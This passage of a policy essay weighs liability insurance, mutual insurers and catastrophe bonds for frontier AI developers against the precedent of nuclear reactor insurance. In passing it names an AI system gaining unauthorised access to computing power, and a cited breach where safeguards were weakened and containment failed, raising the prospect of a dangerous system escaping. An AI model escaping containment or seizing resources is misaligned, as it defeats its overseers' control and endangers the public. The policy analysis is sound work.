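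These were premiums for 1981, although Trout dates the estimate to the 1970s. The difference matters because in March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, so anyone could have reached a similar figure in 1981 by counting one accident in 500 reactor-years. Chernick and colleagues also warn that the official figure isn't strictly comparable. It covers only core melts, but insurers could also lose large sums in other accidents.

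Wood provides a better test, using premiums from before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1973, for a licensing hearing about the same plant, Pennsylvania insurance commissioner Herbert Denenberg had worked out what those premiums implied. Wood applied his method to an accident of the size that later occurred there, which had led to $25 million in settled claims.

| Basis of the estimate | Event | Frequency in reactor-years |
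|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Accident with $25 million of damage | 1 in 33,000 |
| Premiums, 1973 | Accident with $25 million of damage | 1 in 1,060 |
| Premiums, 1973 | Accident with $40–95 million of damage | 1 in 1,700 |
| Premiums, 1981 | Major insured loss | About 1 in 400 |
| Operating record to 1979 | Three Mile Island | 1 in 500 |

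On this comparison, the insurers' estimate was off by a factor of two and the government's by a factor of 66. One accident can't show that the insurers' estimate of one in 1,060 was correct, but it fits reasonably well. Under that estimate, the chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years was 38%, compared with 1.5% under the government's.

Premiums are an imperfect guide to what insurers believed. Wood notes that they may include unusually high profits or a charge for uncertainty. The manager of the insurers' pool had also said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The top layers cost that minimum, so the one-in-1,700 figure may reflect it more than a forecast. The one-in-1,060 figure is somewhat better evidence because it comes from a layer that cost $1,625 per million, which is above the minimum.

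So the insurers' estimate of the danger was probably better than the official study's, though the evidence for this comes largely from one accident. The insurers also judged only the average danger, not which plants were more dangerous.

### What insurers contributed to reactor safety

Insurers pooled their money to cover reactors, and their joint company, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), has a monopoly on part of the compulsory cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium by an Engineering Rating Factor. In the 1980s this factor could lower a premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. The average premium was then about $800,000 a year, so the worst-rated plant would pay around $400,000 more than the best-rated one. That is little money for a nuclear plant. According to figures in Chernick and colleagues' report, replacing a large reactor's electricity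 cost about $6.6 million a week in 1981, so ten hours out of service cost about as much as the yearly difference between the best and worst ratings.

Trout reports that ANI's ratings correlate with the safety assessments of the NRC and of the industry's own inspectors. This suggests that ANI can tell safer plants from less safe ones. However, the ratings partly measure a plant's regulatory record, so part of the correlation is automatic.

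Nuclear operators also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Its forerunner dates from 1973, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of replacement electricity. *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* reports that NEIL had largely replaced the insurers' pool in American property insurance by 2010, but that mutuals play a smaller role in nuclear liability insurance. NEIL is therefore a good precedent for competitors insuring one another, but a weaker one for liability insurance.

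Operators had strong reasons to avoid accidents whatever their premiums, because insurance covered only part of their losses. In 1981, NEIL's policies did not cover the first 26 weeks of an outage, so the owner of a large reactor losing $6.6 million a week would bear about $170 million itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island, ANI paid its full $300 million of property cover, but estimates in 1981 put the cost of decontaminating the reactor at about $1 billion. ANI also paid about $70 million over the years for liability claims, much of it in legal and administrative costs, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New Dawn For Nuclear Insurers?* (2001).

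An AI developer has less to lose directly than a reactor owner does. If its model helps attackers shut down a power grid, the developer still has its data centres and may be able to keep selling the model. Liability therefore has to provide more of the developer's incentive to invest in safety.

The government also has far more power over a reactor than an insurer does. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams include experienced staff from other plants, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a poor inspection also carries a financial penalty.

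The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these bodies differ. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant before, and the utility's president resigned in early 1988 after INPO sharply criticised the company's management. A 30% surcharge on the liability premium would have been trivial compared with the shutdown or the resignation.

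Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than 90%, "in no small part thanks to insurers". Insurers probably helped, but over the same period the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every operator had to be insured, so researchers cannot compare insured reactors with uninsured ones.

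### Requiring developers to buy cover

Trout wants the law to require the few most advanced developers to insure against specified catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. Insurers could not exclude infrastructure failures or harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer they own themselves. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance but did not fund this research.

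No insurer is likely to sell such a policy today. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of the limit a year, but that they would generally refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint company like ANI if the developers did not. At 6–10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, enough for a developer's board to ask how to reduce it.

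Trout expects much less from a law that required many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million each in liability insurance. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use their own captive insurers. Most of the money would then go towards smaller accidents, where customers and ordinary liability already give companies some reason to be careful.

A mutual insurer would give developers a stake in one another's safety. If five members shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, whoever had caused it. They would want to inspect one another's precautions, and the mutual could borrow their engineers, who understand the models.

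But the members might all prefer lenient standards that let them release models quickly. They also compete fiercely, whereas American utilities in the 1980s mostly served separate territories and could share their methods with little risk of helping a competitor. Trout prefers a mutual because its premiums would be lower and it would probably invest more in safety. A joint company owned by insurers would be more independent, and that seems more important here because in a mutual the five rivals would be supervising themselves.

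Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, reaches a similar proposal from a different problem. Several American measures would rely on private auditors to check developers' safety:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors.
- A Connecticut law passed in 2026 sets up a pilot with up to five approved auditors, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court.
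- California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits.

Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay these auditors, giving them a reason to be lenient, as the auditor of Jensen Farms had. An insurer would lose its own money if it approved a dangerous developer. Weil therefore proposes amending the FRONTIER Act to require insurance. The insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights for anyone to download. It would also charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, so developers could lower their premiums by being more open.

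The threat of paying claims may not keep insurers strict when claims are very rare. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss, so that a fair premium is $20 million before expenses. A lax insurer that asks few questions and charges $12 million would take the customer from a strict one. It would then have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim and collecting $120 million. Schwarcz and Wolff found that brokers and customers already press cyber insurers to keep assessments light. A single joint insurer would avoid that competition, which is a considerable advantage of Trout's design.

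### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also take on some of the risk. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damages. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

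Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that as compensation for the uncertainty:

yearly return = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350–500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years.

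To encourage safety, each developer's payment would depend partly on an independent index of its precautions. This incentive would be weak at the bonds' initial size. A developer that halved its payment by improving its score would save $5 million a year, while the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance, according to Reti and Weil. The bonds would also depend on the quality of the index, since investors would probably not inspect the developers. Someone would have to pay for the audits behind the index, which again raises Weil's concern about who chooses the auditor.

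Choosing what triggers payment is also difficult. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, is faster, but the payment may not match the harm. Payment could instead depend on total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible. But a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of a competitor's carelessness, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

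### Should the cost of insurance shape the liability rule?

All these proposals depend on developers being liable. Because it can be very hard to prove what went wrong inside an AI system, many legal scholars favour strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. Trout favours strict liability for catastrophes.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, because many of them already have their own insurance. Suppose a faulty AI system injures someone whose health insurer would pay the $50,000 hospital bill. Under strict liability, the AI company's liability insurer must also cover that bill. The public pays for both kinds of cover, through health premiums and higher prices for AI products. If strict liability prevents less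 harm than this duplication costs, people would be better off without it. Geistfeld concludes that lawmakers should consider how each kind of harm is insured before choosing the liability rule.

This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to every AI accident, but it is a weaker objection to Trout's proposal, which covers only catastrophes. Victims' own policies often exclude such events or have limits far below the loss, so liability insurance would duplicate less of their coverage. Preventing even one catastrophe would also save a great deal.

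### Losses too large or too rare to price

Trout estimates that any one company can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An insurer with a $2 billion limit pays the same for a $2 billion accident as for a $2 trillion one. Its premium therefore gives developers no reason to make the worst accidents less severe, a weakness the nuclear cap shares.

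Weil accepts this but argues that the same precautions often prevent both insurable and uninsurable accidents. Weil's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which safeguards had been weakened and containment failed. Better containment would reduce ordinary claims and also make it harder for a much more dangerous system to escape. The argument is less convincing for safeguards against misuse that has never caused a claim, such as help with designing a biological weapon, because an insurer would save little on ordinary claims by requiring such safeguards.

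For the largest losses, Weil suggests making all the leading developers share the cost, as reactor owners do, and awarding punitive damages after near misses. If an accident caused $10 million of harm but had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion, a court could add $1 billion to the damages to reflect the disaster that the developer risked. This would give developers a reason to prevent accidents too large for anyone to pay for, if courts could estimate the probability of the larger disaster.

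Governments could also cover losses above the private limit. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) notes that catastrophic risks often need such support, but questions whether the public should underwrite a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good. A government that charged nothing for this coverage would repeat the original subsidy to nuclear power.

The lack of past accidents is a harder problem for insurers of AI than it was for insurers of reactors. Around 70 American reactors were operating in 1981, so insurers gained about 70 reactor-years of experience each year. Five AI developers would provide only five developer-years annually. If each developer had a one-in-50 chance of a major accident every year, insurers would see an accident about once every ten years on average, and by then the models would be very different.

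Insurers can still price a danger they know about. Trout notes that life insurers, which had planned for pandemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19, while business-interruption insurers, which had not expected long lockdowns, took heavy losses. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. They lost $32.5 billion from the attacks and then sharply restricted the cover. Naming particular AI catastrophes in the law would at least make insurers study them, though it would not help with one that nobody thought to name.

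### Who would check the developers?

Weil's surcharge for models that are hard to evaluate would encourage developers to share what they know, but a developer could still hide a problem that the insurer didn't know to look for. ANI had less trouble with this because it could draw on the NRC's inspections. AI insurers would need a similar source of information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, partly provides one by requiring major developers to report their safeguards to the government and by protecting whistleblowers.

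Compulsory insurance could also discourage governments from building their own expertise. Weil sees an advantage in officials only having to set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent and follow standard rules. Yet Weil also wants public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect, and officials could hardly provide that without understanding the models. Trout acknowledges the danger, but replies that insurers can develop safety measures that governments later require of everyone, as happened with airbags, and that private regulation works better when companies fear government intervention.

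The nuclear precedent supports combining insurance with government licensing. American reactors have had compulsory insurance since 1957, but throughout that time a government agency with its own engineers has also decided whether each one may operate.
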